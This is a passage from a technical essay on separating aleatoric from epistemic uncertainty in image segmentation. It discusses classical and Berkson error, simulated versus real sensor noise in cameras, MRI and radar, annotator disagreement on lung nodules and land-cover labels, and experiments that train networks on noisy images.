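This is nearly the same procedure as the one for the Berlin reference, except that it uses a vote instead of an entropy. In this literature, though, a small spread means that the network is robust, which is a property of the network and the image together. A robust label can still be wrong. For example, a classifier that outputs label 1 for everything would have a certificate of unlimited radius even on inputs where label 1 is wrong.

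### Classical error and Berkson error

Statisticians have long known that "noisy given true" and "true given noisy" are different problems, and they have two models of measurement error to match. In classical error, the observed values scatter around the true one:

observed = true + error.

In Berkson error, the true values scatter around the observed one:

true = observed + error.

Sherlock and colleagues illustrate classical error with repeated blood-pressure readings from one patient. Berkson error is typical of experiments where someone sets a value in advance. For instance, a technician may plan to add the same concentration of a chemical to every dish, but the actual concentrations vary around the planned one.

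A camera is a measuring device, so its noise is classical error. *Shared and unshared exposure measurement error in occupational cohort studies*, which deals with workers' exposure to hazards, also assumes that measuring devices have classical error. It notes that observed values vary more than true values under classical error and less under Berkson error. In the one-pixel example, the clean brightness has a variance of 0.25, and the noise raises the variance of the readings to 0.5.

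The Berlin simulation follows this order, because it starts from clean images and generates noisy versions of them. Its only mistake, in these terms, is that it does not then infer the possible clean images from a noisy one. Other methods add noise to an image that already contains some, as in the test-time augmentation of the fetal brain scans. Treating the noisier copies as possible versions of the true scene would amount to assuming Berkson error. In the one-pixel example, these supposed true values would have a variance of 0.75, three times the real figure.

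Martin and Elster (2021), in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning*, work out when this shortcut is legitimate. They study networks that predict a number from noisy inputs. Suppose that the true inputs follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation λ, and the sensor's noise has standard deviation σ. For a reading x, the true input then has

mean = x / (1 + σ²/λ²) and variance = σ² / (1 + σ²/λ²).

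If λ and σ are both 0.1, the true value behind a reading of 0.2 is most likely 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The reading is unusually high, probably in part because of an upward error. Adding noise to the reading would instead produce values around 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two distributions agree only if λ is very large compared with σ, so that every true value was about equally plausible before the measurement (a flat prior).

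Martin and Elster use a flat prior in their experiments, so at test time they do add noise to the reading. They average the predictions of many dropout networks for each noisy input and call the variance of these averages across the inputs aleatoric. But they also account for the noise during training. For every example, they draw several inputs that could be the true one and adjust the network so that its predictions for them explain the recorded output. The network then learns how outputs relate to true inputs rather than the blurred relation between outputs and noisy inputs.

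They tested this on functions they knew exactly. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the predicted interval contained the correct value. This percentage should be about 95%.

| Function | Treatment of input noise | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.07 | σ = 0.10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curve with one input | Modelled | 97 | 93 | 91 |
| Curve with one input | Ignored | 90 | 82 | 72 |
| Function of five inputs | Modelled | 96 | 92 | 79 |
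| Function of five inputs | Ignored | 80 | 63 | 42 |

Part of the improvement is expected, since the intervals that ignore input noise cover only epistemic uncertainty and are narrower. But the new intervals are about the right width for weak noise, and the predictions are nearly as accurate. The method doesn't estimate how noisy the inputs are. When Martin and Elster fitted σ during training, it often shrank to zero, so they fixed its ratio to the output noise before training.

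A flat prior is much less plausible for photographs. Clean roofs are fairly smooth, and a photograph with independent noise on every pixel doesn't look like any of them. The prior can matter a great deal even for one pixel. For a reading of 0.9, adding more noise and applying a threshold of 0.5 gives label 1 in 79% of copies, which is close to the correct 83% if bright and dark pixels are equally common. If only one pixel in ten is bright, the correct probability drops to 36%, but the simulation still gives 79%.

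If a program could draw clean images from p(x₀ | x), a network trained on clean images would be the right tool. For a reading of 0.9 in the original example, 83% of the draws would be exactly 1 and the rest exactly 0, so all three thresholds would agree on every draw. The simulation therefore goes wrong more because it feeds the network noisy images than because the network was trained on clean ones.

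### When the simulation gives the right answer

With a threshold of 0.5, noise changed the label of 15.9% of pixels in the simulation. That is also the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on these noisy pixels, so in this respect the simulation measured a real property of the sensor. It succeeded because the noise model is correct, the clean scene determines the label, the classifier is Bayes-optimal for noisy images, and the result is an average over scenes.

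Simulated noise is often Gaussian for convenience. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Deep Learning Classification with Noise in Discrete Inputs* (2023) notes that most networks that account for noisy inputs assume a normal distribution, and develops an alternative for discrete inputs. If the simulated σ is 0.25 but the real σ is 0.5, the simulation predicts an error rate of 2.3%, while the sensor's noise causes one of 15.9%.

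The condition on labels excludes carports and faint tumour borders, where the label stays uncertain even in a clean scene.

The last two conditions are easiest to see when bright pixels are rare. If one in ten is bright, the best threshold rises to 1.05, because a moderately high reading is more likely to come from a dark pixel with a large error. Noise then causes mistakes on 1.8% of dark pixels and 54% of bright ones, or 7.0% overall, compared with 15.9% for a threshold of 0.5. A threshold of 1.05 would mislabel every clean bright pixel, so training on clean images wouldn't lead a classifier to it. For the same reason, the experimenter has to compare the outputs with the true labels, not with the network's output for the clean image. Only the 7.0% describes the sensor's effect on this population, since a doctor or mapmaker who has only the photograph doesn't know whether the 1.8% or the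 54% error rate applies.

Even under all four conditions, the simulation recovers the error rate, not the variance or entropy of the aleatoric uncertainty. Many simulations record how much the output probability varies, so here the classifier outputs the correct probability p = p(y = 1 | x) instead of a label. The average aleatoric variance is the mean of p(1 − p) over all readings. The output spread is the variance of p across the noisy copies of one scene, averaged over scenes. The table shows both for equally common dark and bright pixels.

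| Noise σ | Aleatoric variance | Output spread (variance) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| 0.5 | 0.112 | 0.062 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 0.235 | 0.014 |

When the noise is weak, the aleatoric variance and the output spread are nearly equal. As the noise grows, the aleatoric variance approaches its maximum of 0.25, but the spread peaks and then falls. It falls because, when the noise overwhelms the signal, no noisy copy contains much evidence, and the correct output is close to 0.5 for all of them.

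The gap has an exact form. Let Δ be the difference between the classifier's average output for bright pixels and its average output for dark ones. For a classifier that outputs correct probabilities, the variance of p over all readings is Δ/4. The difference between the two classes accounts for Δ²/4 of this, which leaves a spread of Δ(1 − Δ)/4 among copies of the same scene. The aleatoric variance is (1 − Δ)/4. Therefore

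output spread = Δ × aleatoric variance.

Δ is 0.93 at σ = 0.25 and 0.06 at σ = 2. With a perfect classifier, the noisiest sensor would therefore appear almost as harmless as the best one. The Berlin values rise steadily with the noise, but they come from a network that never learned to lower its confidence on noisy images.

### Noise that the network has never seen

For the clean-trained U-Net, the added noise is a distribution shift, so at least some of the uncertainty it causes is epistemic.

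Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied a simple version of this problem in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*. They simulated models that predict a disease from a measurement such as blood pressure, then applied them to data measured more or less precisely than the original data. They checked calibration by regressing the actual outcomes on the models' scores. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that the predicted probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. The table gives averages for models with one measurement.

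| Measurement noise in use | AUROC when fitted | AUROC in use | Calibration slope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Higher than in the fitting data | 0.745 | 0.655 | 0.38 |
| The same | 0.700 | 0.700 | 1.00 |
| Lower than in the fitting data | 0.655 | 0.745 | 3.11 |

Noise that is the same in both settings makes the predictions less accurate but leaves them calibrated, because the model's fitted weights already account for it. A model fitted only to precise measurements gives noisy ones too much weight. With a calibration slope of 0.38, a predicted probability of 0.88 corresponds to an actual probability of about 0.68. Luijken and colleagues conclude that miscalibration comes from the change in measurement noise between settings, not from noise itself. A segmentation network trained on clean images and applied to noisy ones matches the first row.

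Other researchers add noise to images because it is unfamiliar to the network. Christensen and colleagues included it among their synthetic shifts. *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation* (Rey, Mnih and colleagues, 2025) uses it to create out-of-distribution inputs for networks that map land from satellite images. One of the paper's datasets, PASTIS, contains 2,433 image series of French farmland, each with up to 61 images taken over about a year, and labels for 18 crops.

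Rey and colleagues chose about a fifth of the larger fields in each series at random and added Gaussian noise to them in every image and colour channel. On average, this altered 17.5% of the pixels. A noise level of 0.25 means that the noise's standard deviation is a quarter of the channel's normal variation. They then tested whether the uncertainty map showed which pixels were noisy. For each possible uncertainty cut-off, they computed the share of flagged pixels that were noisy and the share of noisy pixels that were flagged. They didn't count uncertainty about an untouched pixel as an error if the network had mislabelled that pixel.

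The maps detected the noisy pixels well only when the test noise was much stronger than the training noise. When the two levels were equal, the noisy pixels had nearly the same entropy as the untouched ones. Entropy worked better than one minus the highest class probability. Ensembles were generally best on the farmland data, while SSNs did best on ForTy, a worldwide dataset of about 200,000 samples of forest and other land cover. There, noise in a uniform area stood out clearly in one example, but noise in an area with a complicated structure did not.

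Rey and colleagues did not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, which they consider difficult in practice. Two other papers use the same kind of test and call it aleatoric. In *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Superpixel-Mix* (2021), Franchi, Belkhir and colleagues trained networks on ordinary street scenes and tested them on scenes with artificial rain, fog, noise, blur and other damage. They define aleatoric uncertainty through noise on the input, so they classify these tests as aleatoric, but they also say the damaged images are meant to mimic a distribution shift.

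Their results fit the second description better. The baseline network's class-averaged IoU was 76.5% on normal scenes, 59.0% in rain and 40.9% on the set with noise and blur. Superpixel-Mix, which recombines pieces of training images, raised the last figure to 42.6%. An ensemble raised it to 43.4% and had the best calibration of all the methods. Franchi and colleagues conclude that their technique helps reduce both kinds of uncertainty, but none of these methods removed noise or blur from the test images.

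In *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks*, Bramlage and Curio (2025) tested an extra network that estimates the errors of an existing network, which judges distances in photographs of rooms. The extra network receives the photograph and the existing network's prediction. When they added seven levels of Gaussian noise to the photographs, the estimated uncertainty rose with the noise. It also rose, though slightly less, when the extra network received the noisy photograph with the prediction for the clean one. They take this as confirmation that the extra network captures an aleatoric component.

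The test shows that the extra network responds to the photograph. But none of the altered training images described in the paper contained added noise, so the rise could equally be a response to unfamiliar input. Elsewhere, the paper treats flipped photographs as a distribution shift.

### Training on the noise

A network trained on noisy images with their correct labels can learn how likely each label is for a given noisy image. Its output then estimates p(y | x), and the noise is no longer a distribution shift. The entropy of that output for a single image is the aleatoric estimate, so there is no need to add more noise or compare noisy copies.

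Rey and colleagues' farmland results show roughly how much this changes. The table shows the mean IoU in per cent for two networks with the same transformer architecture.

| Training images | Test images | Standard network | SSN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Clean | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Clean | Noise level 0.25 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Noise level 0.25 | Noise level 0.25 | 64.3 | 65.3 |

The clean-trained standard network lost 5.0 points under the noise, and training on the same noise recovered 4.5 of them. For the SSN, it recovered almost the whole drop. Most of the drop was therefore epistemic, and treating the clean-trained networks' drop as aleatoric would overstate the aleatoric part by roughly a factor of ten.

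That factor applies only to this noise and this dataset. The noise was fairly weak, and a network with dozens of images of the same field can average much of it away. A single noisy photograph would probably lose more detail permanently. Training on noise may also have improved the networks in other ways. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of uncertainty, but the entropy of the noisy pixels fell in the same way once the networks had trained on the noise.

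Training noise can be useful even if it doesn't match the test noise exactly. On noisy test images, networks trained at the wrong noise level still did better than networks trained on clean images. But their probabilities can still be wrong. In the one-pixel example, a classifier trained with σ = 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.83 to a reading of 0.9. If the actual σ is 1, the correct probability is 0.60.

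One remedy would be to give the network each image's noise level. For a reading of 0.9, it should then output 0.998 at σ = 0.25, 0.83 at σ = 0.5 and 0.60 at σ = 1. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) tested networks with two inputs, one for the data and one for the noise. It compared an ordinary network with several methods for epistemic uncertainty, including dropout, ensembles of five and Flipout, which learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight. The networks had to separate two interlocking crescents of points and recognise small pictures of clothes.

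After training at a single noise level, only ensembles and Flipout became clearly less confident as the stated noise increased. On the crescents, the other methods stayed confident even when the stated noise was ten times the training level. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich then trained networks on the crescents with up to five noise levels, but most of the networks learned to ignore the second input, and their confidence barely changed with the noise.

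The set-up may explain why. According to their description, the first input always received the original data point, and only the second varied with the noise level. The first input was equally informative at every level, so a Bayes-optimal classifier would also ignore the second. It seems more likely that the ensembles trained at one level lost confidence because the values in the second input were unfamiliar. This effect disappears when training covers a wider range of levels, as it did on the French fields. To learn how noise affects the label, a network needs examples in which the noise has corrupted the data.

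## How much of the ambiguity in real images does simulated sensor noise cover?

A network trained on noisy images can learn how noise affects the label, but what it learns applies to real photographs only if the simulated noise resembles real sensor noise. Even perfectly simulated noise would account for only part of the uncertainty, because people also disagree about labels in sharp, well-lit images.

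### Noise in a camera

A camera sensor counts photons, which arrive at random. If a pixel receives *N* photons on average during an exposure, the probability of counting exactly *k* is

P(k) = Nᵏ e⁻ᴺ / k!

This is a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also *N*. The fluctuation, called shot noise, has a standard deviation of √N. A pixel that receives 10,000 photons on average varies by about 100, or 1%, and a pixel that receives 100 varies by about 10, or 10%. Bright pixels therefore have more noise in absolute terms but less in proportion to their brightness.

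The electronics add noise even in the dark. Heat releases stray charges, and the circuits that amplify and read the signal fluctuate too. Engineers usually model this part, often called read noise, as Gaussian noise with a fixed variance *b*. For a pixel with noise-free brightness *y*, the two sources together give

variance = a·y + b,

where *a* sets the strength of the shot noise.

In *Modeling and Estimation of Signal-Dependent and Correlated Noise*, Azzari, Borges and Foi (2018) measured the noise of a real smartphone sensor using 30 photographs of two bananas against a dark background, all taken with the same settings. Nothing in the scene moved, so any change in a pixel between photographs was noise. The table gives the variance they measured at four brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 1, next to a line with a = 0.004 and b = 0.0001 that roughly fits the first three.

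| Average brightness | Measured variance | 0.004y + 0.0001 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.025 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 0.3 | 0.0014 | 0.0013 |
| 0.7 | 0.0029 | 0.0029 |
| 0.95 | 0.0024 | 0.0039 |

The last row doesn't fit the line because of clipping. A sensor can't record anything brighter than its maximum, so it cuts off the upward errors of nearly white pixels. For a pixel with a true brightness of 0.96, the line gives a variance of 0.0039. Clipping at 1 lowers the average to 0.95 and the variance to 0.0024, which matches the photographs.

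Most simulations instead add Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation everywhere. Suppose it is 0.037, which matches this sensor's noise at a brightness of 0.3. In sunlight, a roof has a brightness of 0.6 and the pavement 0.4. In the shade, with a tenth of the light, these fall to 0.06 and 0.04. The table shows how often a single pixel would land on the wrong side of the best threshold between the two surfaces.

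| Noise | Errors in sunlight | Errors in shade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fitted to the sensor | 1.4% | 28% |
| Same everywhere | 0.3% | 39% |

The uniform noise makes sunlit roofs look too reliable and shaded ones too unreliable, so an uncertainty map built from it would misplace some of the uncertainty, even if the map's average over the image were right.

The Poisson noise in the Berlin dataset has a different fault. According to their formula, Wang and colleagues add a random count with a fixed mean to every pixel, regardless of its brightness. If their noise levels are percentages, the highest level brightens every pixel by about 20 on the 0–255 scale, with a standard deviation of only 4.5. Real shot noise varies around the true brightness and doesn't raise it on average. Apart from clipping, uniform brightening removes no information, since a network could learn to subtract it. But for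 a network trained only on the original images, it is another distribution shift. That may be why the reference at the highest level is about as large for Poisson noise as for Gaussian noise, even though the Gaussian noise has more than four times the standard deviation.

### Correlated noise, MRI and radar

Simulations also tend to draw each pixel's noise independently. In a real sensor, charge in one pixel can influence its neighbours, which Azzari and colleagues call cross-talk. Most colour cameras add further correlation through demosaicing. Each pixel records only red, green or blue light, and software fills in the two missing colours from nearby pixels, copying their noise as well. JPEG compression discards fine detail in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, which removes some of the noise but adds errors that follow the blocks. Rounding brightness to whole numbers adds very little error, with a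 standard deviation of about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 255.

Correlation in the noise matters because a segmentation network combines many pixels. Averaging 16 pixels reduces the standard deviation by a factor of four if their noise is independent, but only by a factor of two if every pair of pixels has a correlation of 0.2. Independent noise is therefore easier to average away than the correlated noise in a finished photograph.

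Other instruments need other formulas. An MRI scanner with one receiving coil measures two components of a signal, each with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and the image shows their combined magnitude:

M = √((A + n₁)² + n₂²),

where *A* is the true signal and *n₁* and *n₂* are the two errors. *M* follows a Rician distribution. When *A* is several times σ, the result is close to ordinary Gaussian noise. When *A* is zero, the average reading is 1.25σ, because a magnitude can't be negative. Adding Gaussian noise to a finished scan, as in the fetal brain experiments, is thus a fair imitation for bright tissue and a poor one for dark regions.

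In a radar image, each pixel combines echoes from many small objects on the ground, which reinforce or cancel one another. The resulting grain, called speckle, multiplies the brightness:

z = y·s, with mean(s) = 1 and variance(s) = 1/L,

where *L* is the number of independent measurements averaged. With a single measurement, the standard deviation of the noise equals the brightness itself. Speckle also depends on how the objects are arranged, so a second image from exactly the same position, taken before anything on the ground has moved, can show almost the same grain. Repeating the measurement then helps very little, unlike with a camera.

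### The noise in a "clean" image

Simulations start from images that already contain some noise. The Berlin scenes, for example, contain noise from the aerial photographs that cover the 3D models. The rendering program also adds a little grain, because it estimates the light in each pixel by tracing random rays and stops once the noise falls below a set threshold.

The variances of independent noise sources add, so if a photograph already has noise with a standard deviation of 3 and the simulation adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, the total standard deviation is about 4. But the original noise is identical in all 50 copies, so the spread of the outputs reflects only the added noise.

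An experimenter can estimate the original noise by finding many areas of uniform brightness and comparing the variance within each area to its average brightness. This works best on raw sensor data. A compressed photograph has lost part of the noise, and the variance of the rest no longer changes linearly with brightness. In a textured area such as a gravel roof, noise is also hard to tell from real detail.

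### Ambiguity that no sensor causes

*Delving Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation via Vision Foundation Models* (2026) writes aleatoric uncertainty as two independent errors, one added to the image and one added to the label:

observed image = x + ξ, observed label = y + ε.

Simulating input noise varies only the input error ξ. The formula is useful because it also includes the label error ε, but the two errors are rarely independent in practice, since annotators make more mistakes where a scan is grainier. Several common kinds of ambiguity fit neither term, because an image can be free of error and still not determine the label.

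**Limited resolution** is one of them. A pixel that covers half roof and half pavement can have the same brightness as a pixel that lies entirely on a slightly darker roof. This affects small objects most. *Quantifying the Resolution Ceiling of Prototype-Based Few-Shot Segmentation* (Cho, 2026) measured 2,614 nodules in LIDC-IDRI, the lung collection used in many of the experiments above. The median diameter was 7.8 mm, but a typical nodule was only 69% as wide, or about 5.4 mm, on the slice that a two-dimensional network receives. If pixels are 0.7 mm wide, which is plausible for a chest scan, almost half of such a nodule's pixels lie in its outermost ring.

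A network can also lose detail that is present in the image. Cho calculated that if one published method labels whole cells of its coarse internal grid, its Dice score on nodules of 5 to 8 mm can't exceed 19%. That limit is epistemic, because a network with a finer grid could do better on the same scan.

**Occlusion** leaves part of the scene out of the image. The tilted views of Berlin hide and reveal parts of buildings, so they go further than sensor noise. But the spread across those views measures how the output changes with the camera's position, not how many different walls could stand behind the same tree in one photograph.

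**Vague objects** have no exact border. *Confidence-Based Annotation Of Brain Tumours In Ultrasound* (2025) argues that a yes-or-no mask makes sense only if the object can be separated from the rest of the image, and that diffuse brain tumours in ultrasound can't be, because they grow into the surrounding tissue. It proposes that annotators mark their confidence instead of drawing one line. A noise-free scanner would show the gradual transition more clearly, but the tumour would still have no exact border.

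**Faulty or inconsistent labels** are a further source. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Noisy Labels in Earth Observation* (Kondylatos, Bountos and colleagues, 2025) classifies them for satellite data. Some come from unreliable procedures, such as combining national maps that each country made differently. Others arise because experts can't tell two signals apart, as when the atmosphere produces the same pattern in a radar image as a swelling volcano. In a dataset of Japanese landslides, experts drew accurate outlines in the field, but the outlines don't line up exactly with the radar images. Under a fixed definition of the true label, this shift is an error in the data, not ambiguity in the image, but a network trained on the outlines will still learn to be uncertain along every landslide's edge. The fourth source is chance in the event itself. With the same weather and vegetation, a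 wildfire may start on one day and not on another.

### Ten votes on a neighbourhood

Class definitions can be ambiguous too, as a dataset of city neighbourhoods shows. Local climate zones divide land into 17 classes by building height, building density and ground cover. *So2Sat LCZ42* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2019) labels about 400,000 pairs of satellite images with these classes, each pair covering 320 by 320 metres.

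The official definitions of the 17 classes overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and a better image would not help in either case. If buildings 6 metres high cover 45% of an area, paving covers another 45% and grass covers 10%, the area meets every condition for both "compact low-rise" and "large low-rise". If the buildings instead cover 15%, paving 45% and grass 40%, the area fits none of the classes.

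Zhu and colleagues checked their labels by giving ten experts the outlines of the labelled areas in ten European cities, without the labels, and asking them to choose a class for each. The team also included slums from nine cities elsewhere, because European cities have few. Averaged over the classes, about 80% of the votes agreed with the original label. The team then replaced each label with the majority's choice, which raised agreement to 85%. Some of that increase was inevitable, because the new labels came from the same votes used to check them.

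The experts voted in Google Earth, which has sharp aerial photographs and 3D models of these cities' buildings. They did not judge the satellite images, whose pixels are 10 metres wide, so noise in the satellite's sensors caused none of their disagreement. They mostly confused neighbouring classes, such as compact low-rise with compact mid-rise, or bushes with scattered trees. This is good evidence that people can disagree substantially for reasons that simulated input noise does not cover.

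For the same reason, the votes don't measure the aleatoric uncertainty of the satellite images. Someone who saw only a satellite patch of 32 × 32 pixels would probably be much less sure of a building's height. The best of three classifiers that Zhu and colleagues trained on the optical images was right 61% of the time. The gap between 61% and 85% doesn't measure the lost detail, because they tested the classifiers on cities outside the training data, which adds epistemic uncertainty.

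Zhu and colleagues also left some difficult cases out of the dataset by moving the borders of most natural areas inwards by 160 metres, half the width of a patch, so that fewer patches would cover two classes. The experts voted on whole areas, so every patch cut from an area has the same ten votes, even if some of those patches are less typical of the class than others.

A single figure such as 85% also does not determine the entropy. The entropy is 0.61 bits if the remaining 15% of votes all go to one class, and 1.21 bits if they are spread evenly over the other 16 classes.

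Wang and colleagues published the votes as the third of their uncertainty datasets and trained a network on the share of votes for each class instead of the majority's choice. Accuracy hardly changed, but the average gap between the network's confidence and its accuracy fell from 9.8 to 5.8 percentage points. They call the experts' uncertainty irreducible because it reflects the ambiguity of the classes, but this is true only while the classification scheme stays fixed. Zhu's team held meetings and wrote a decision rule before labelling because people interpreted the definitions differently.

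### What annotators disagree about

Radiologists disagree even more about small lung nodules. In Cho's count, all four radiologists outlined only 33.9% of the nodules, and 29.2% were outlined by only one. These figures come from the second reading, after the radiologists had compared marks. If we treat the share of radiologists who outlined a nodule as the probability that it is there, the average uncertainty about its presence is about 0.57 bits. This estimate is rough because it uses four opinions per nodule and ignores places nobody marked.

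Small groups of annotators also distort the label variance that Hu and colleagues used as the true aleatoric uncertainty. If a share *p* of all radiologists would mark a pixel, the true variance is p(1 − p), but the variance among *D* of them is on average

p(1 − p)(1 − 1/D).

With four radiologists, the variance between their outlines, which is used as the ground truth, is a quarter too low on average. Hu and colleagues also tested their model on prostate scans with three outlines each, where the variance is a third too low on average. It can also take only two values there, 0 when the annotators agree and 0.22 when they don't, so it can't distinguish a slightly doubtful pixel from a very doubtful one. This may partly explain why the model's estimates had a correlation of only 0.345 with the annotators' disagreement on the prostate, about half the value for lungs. Kendall and Gal's method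 reached 0.299.

More annotators would correct this statistical error, but not the mixture of causes behind the disagreement. Zepf, Frellsen and Feragen (2024), in *Navigating Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation*, describe an annotator's outline as

A = f(C, b, ε),

where *C* is the true outline, *b* is the annotator's systematic bias and ε is a random drawing error. The bias can come from a different reading of an ambiguous image, but also from a personal style or a lack of skill. A student who always draws tumours too large adds disagreement without making the scan any more ambiguous.

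The cause of the variation affects which model is suitable. In one set of prostate scans, six annotators drew almost the same outline, and Zepf and colleagues attribute the small differences to drawing errors. The softmax output of a plain U-Net matched the annotators' entropy as well as an SSN did, while a Probabilistic U-Net and an ensemble with one network per annotator appeared to overestimate it. Zepf and colleagues conclude that a plain network is enough when the differences are small and random, but not when annotators favour clearly different outlines. The test set had only seven images, so the ranking of the methods is tentative, but the argument for a plain network doesn't depend on it. If annotators differ only through random errors, their average is close to the true outline, and there is little reason to model the variation.

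Lung nodules are the opposite case, because radiologists disagree about whether there is anything to outline. This disagreement dominates the generalised energy distance, the standard score for sets of masks. Two outlines that overlap by 80% are 0.2 apart, but an outline and an empty mask are always 1 apart, however small the nodule. Zepf and colleagues added one score for presence alone and another for the shape of non-empty masks. Across 1,980 test images, a different model did best on each of the three scores.

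When each image has several outlines, a model can try to separate the annotators' habits from the image. *Interpretable Probabilistic Medical Image Segmentation via Gaussian Process* (2026) gives each annotator a bias and a variance, which shift and blur the scores the model computes from the scan. A hospital could use the result to decide whether to train its annotators to follow the same rules or to ask each one to work more carefully. So far, an annotator's bias and variance stay the same for every image, so the model can't represent a radiologist who is cautious only about faint tumours.

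### Repeating the scan and changing the reader

Disagreement between people who look at the same scan doesn't measure how much would change with a new scan. That change may be large in dim or fast imaging. For the smartphone sensor above, noise alone puts 28% of individual shaded pixels on the wrong side of the threshold, and Azzari and colleagues note that thermal noise can dominate in low light. A car's camera can't avoid this problem at night by using a long exposure, because movement would blur the picture.

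*Assessing the reliability of Response Evaluation Criteria In Solid Tumors (RECIST)*, a review of tumour measurements, describes a study by Oxnard and colleagues in which 30 people with lung cancer had two CT scans within 15 minutes. The tumours could not have grown in that time, yet the changes in their measured size ranged from a 23% decrease to a 31% increase. By the usual criteria, three patients would have been classed as getting worse. But the patients' position and breathing also differed between scans, so sensor noise was only one of the causes.

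*Measurement Variability of Persistent Pulmonary Subsolid Nodules on Same-Day Repeat CT* allows a rough comparison of the variation due to the scan and the variation due to the reader. Patients with faint lung nodules had two scans on one day, and either the same radiologist or a different one measured the second scan. The table gives the standard deviation of the measured diameter as a fraction of its mean. If the scan and reader effects are independent, their variances add, and the last column gives the share of the variance that remains when the reader stays the same.

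| Longest diameter | Same reader | Different reader | Share without a change of reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole nodule | 0.036 | 0.057 | 40% |
| Solid part | 0.067 | 0.131 | 26% |

That share includes the effects of the patient's position, breathing and the reader's own inconsistency as well as noise, so noise alone probably accounts for less than 40% of the variation in one case and less than 26% in the other. The calculation is crude because it starts from averages over many nodules and leaves out any extra disagreement between readers that noise causes. It also concerns diameters, not the labels of individual pixels.

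In two MRI studies, measured lesion size depended partly on the reader. *Inter- and intra-rater variability of MRI-based lesion size measurements in active surveillance* found that the sizes of prostate cancer lesions differed more between radiologists than between two measurements by the same radiologist four weeks apart. *Test–retest, inter- and intra-rater reproducibility of size measurements* compared measurements of bone-marrow lesions after changing only the patient's position, only the reader, or both. With both changed, most measurements on standard images agreed to within about 6 mm. On diffusion images, which are usually noisier, the limit was 8.5 mm, and one reader's measurements were larger by up to 2.1 mm on average. Random noise could widen the limits, but a consistent difference between readers more likely comes from how they decide where a lesion ends.

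None of these studies shows how much of the variation comes from each source: sensor noise, resolution, vague borders, class definitions and annotators' habits. Repeated scans don't reveal every source either. If the resolution is too low to show where a nodule ends, it is too low in both scans, and two radiologists who follow the same convention may measure the same wrong diameter each time.

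## What kind of experiment could isolate the aleatoric part?

Repeated scans and extra annotators each show some of the variation in real labels, but neither gives p(label | observed image), the distribution that defines aleatoric uncertainty. To isolate this uncertainty, an experiment needs a result that doesn't depend on the errors of any particular network. Running a network trained on clean images on noisy copies doesn't meet this requirement, because the network never learned which labels go with noisy images. The obvious fix is to train the network on noisy images.

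### Training on the noise

Shaw, Sudre and colleagues (2021) ran such an experiment on brain scans in *A Decoupled Uncertainty Model for MRI Segmentation Quality Estimation*, keeping the scans and masks fixed and varying only the damage. Their networks outline grey matter and estimate how much uncertainty each kind of image fault adds. The researchers started with 272 scans that looked free of faults, then simulated noise, radio-frequency spikes, blur, patient movement and wrap-around, in which part of the head appears on the wrong side of the image. They applied the damage in k-space, the table of spatial frequencies that an MRI scanner records and software turns into an image. Gaussian noise added there becomes Rician noise in the finished scan, as it does in a real scanner.

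Each network outputs a mask and, at every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel), a variance σ². The penalty is

L = CE/σ² + ½ log σ²,

where CE is the cross-entropy. For a given average CE, the best variance is twice that value. If the average is 0.1 on clean scans and 0.3 on noisy ones, the variance should rise from 0.2 to 0.6, and the noise has added 0.4. But the penalty depends only on the sum, so a network with two variance outputs could divide the 0.6 between them in any way. Shaw and colleagues fix the division by training in three stages:

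1. They train a task network on clean scans only. Its variance is the uncertainty of the task itself.
2. For each kind of fault, they train a teacher network on a mixture in which about half of the scans have that fault. The teacher outputs two variances. An extra penalty pulls one towards the task network's variance, so the other has to account for the rest.
3. They train a student network on all the faults. It outputs the task variance and one variance per fault, and extra penalties pull each towards the output of the matching earlier network.

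On test scans with simulated faults, the average fault variance had a rank correlation of −0.850 with the Dice score, compared with 0.326 for the scan's signal-to-noise ratio. Shaw and colleagues then tested 40 real scans that had failed inspection. These had no correct masks to compare against, so raters scored the predicted masks from 1 to 4 without seeing the scans. The correlation between fault variance and these scores was −0.745. The published p-values are consistent with a sample of about 60 scans, not 40, so the test may also have included some good scans, which would make a strong correlation easier to get.

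These results show that the variance predicts poor segmentations, but not that it equals the aleatoric uncertainty, because the variance covers every error the network makes in training. A network that has seen too few noisy scans will have a high cross-entropy on them, and this design attributes the excess to the noise.

Adding up the variances also assumes that the sources are independent, which can't be exactly right for labels. A carport that half of the annotators mark as building already has 1 bit of uncertainty in a clean image, the maximum for a yes-or-no label, so noise can't add any. In very noisy scans, the student's task variance fell even though the task was no easier, and some uncertainty from one fault appeared in the outputs for others. Faults that the inspectors overlooked in the "clean" scans would inflate the task variance.

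Subtracting average entropies avoids the first problem:

uncertainty added by noise = average H(label | noisy image) − average H(label | clean image).

This difference is never negative, because on average noise can't add information about the label, and it is zero for the carport. For the single bright or dark pixel with a noise level of 0.5, it is 0.51 − 0 = 0.51 bits. However, a network can only estimate the two entropies, and its estimates depend on how it was trained.

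Sambyal, Krishnan and Bathula (2021), in *Towards Reducing Aleatoric Uncertainty for Medical Imaging Tasks*, illustrate how large that dependence can be. They trained brain-tumour networks with Kendall and Gal's learned noise. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images lowered the average aleatoric estimate in tumours from 0.0176 to 0.0077, and adding noise that another network had estimated lowered it to 0.0015. The Dice score was 0.784 without added noise, 0.784 with Gaussian noise and 0.790 with the estimated noise. Only the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty fell, because no change in training can make a given scan less ambiguous, although the paper presents the result as a reduction in the uncertainty itself.

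### Tasks with known answers

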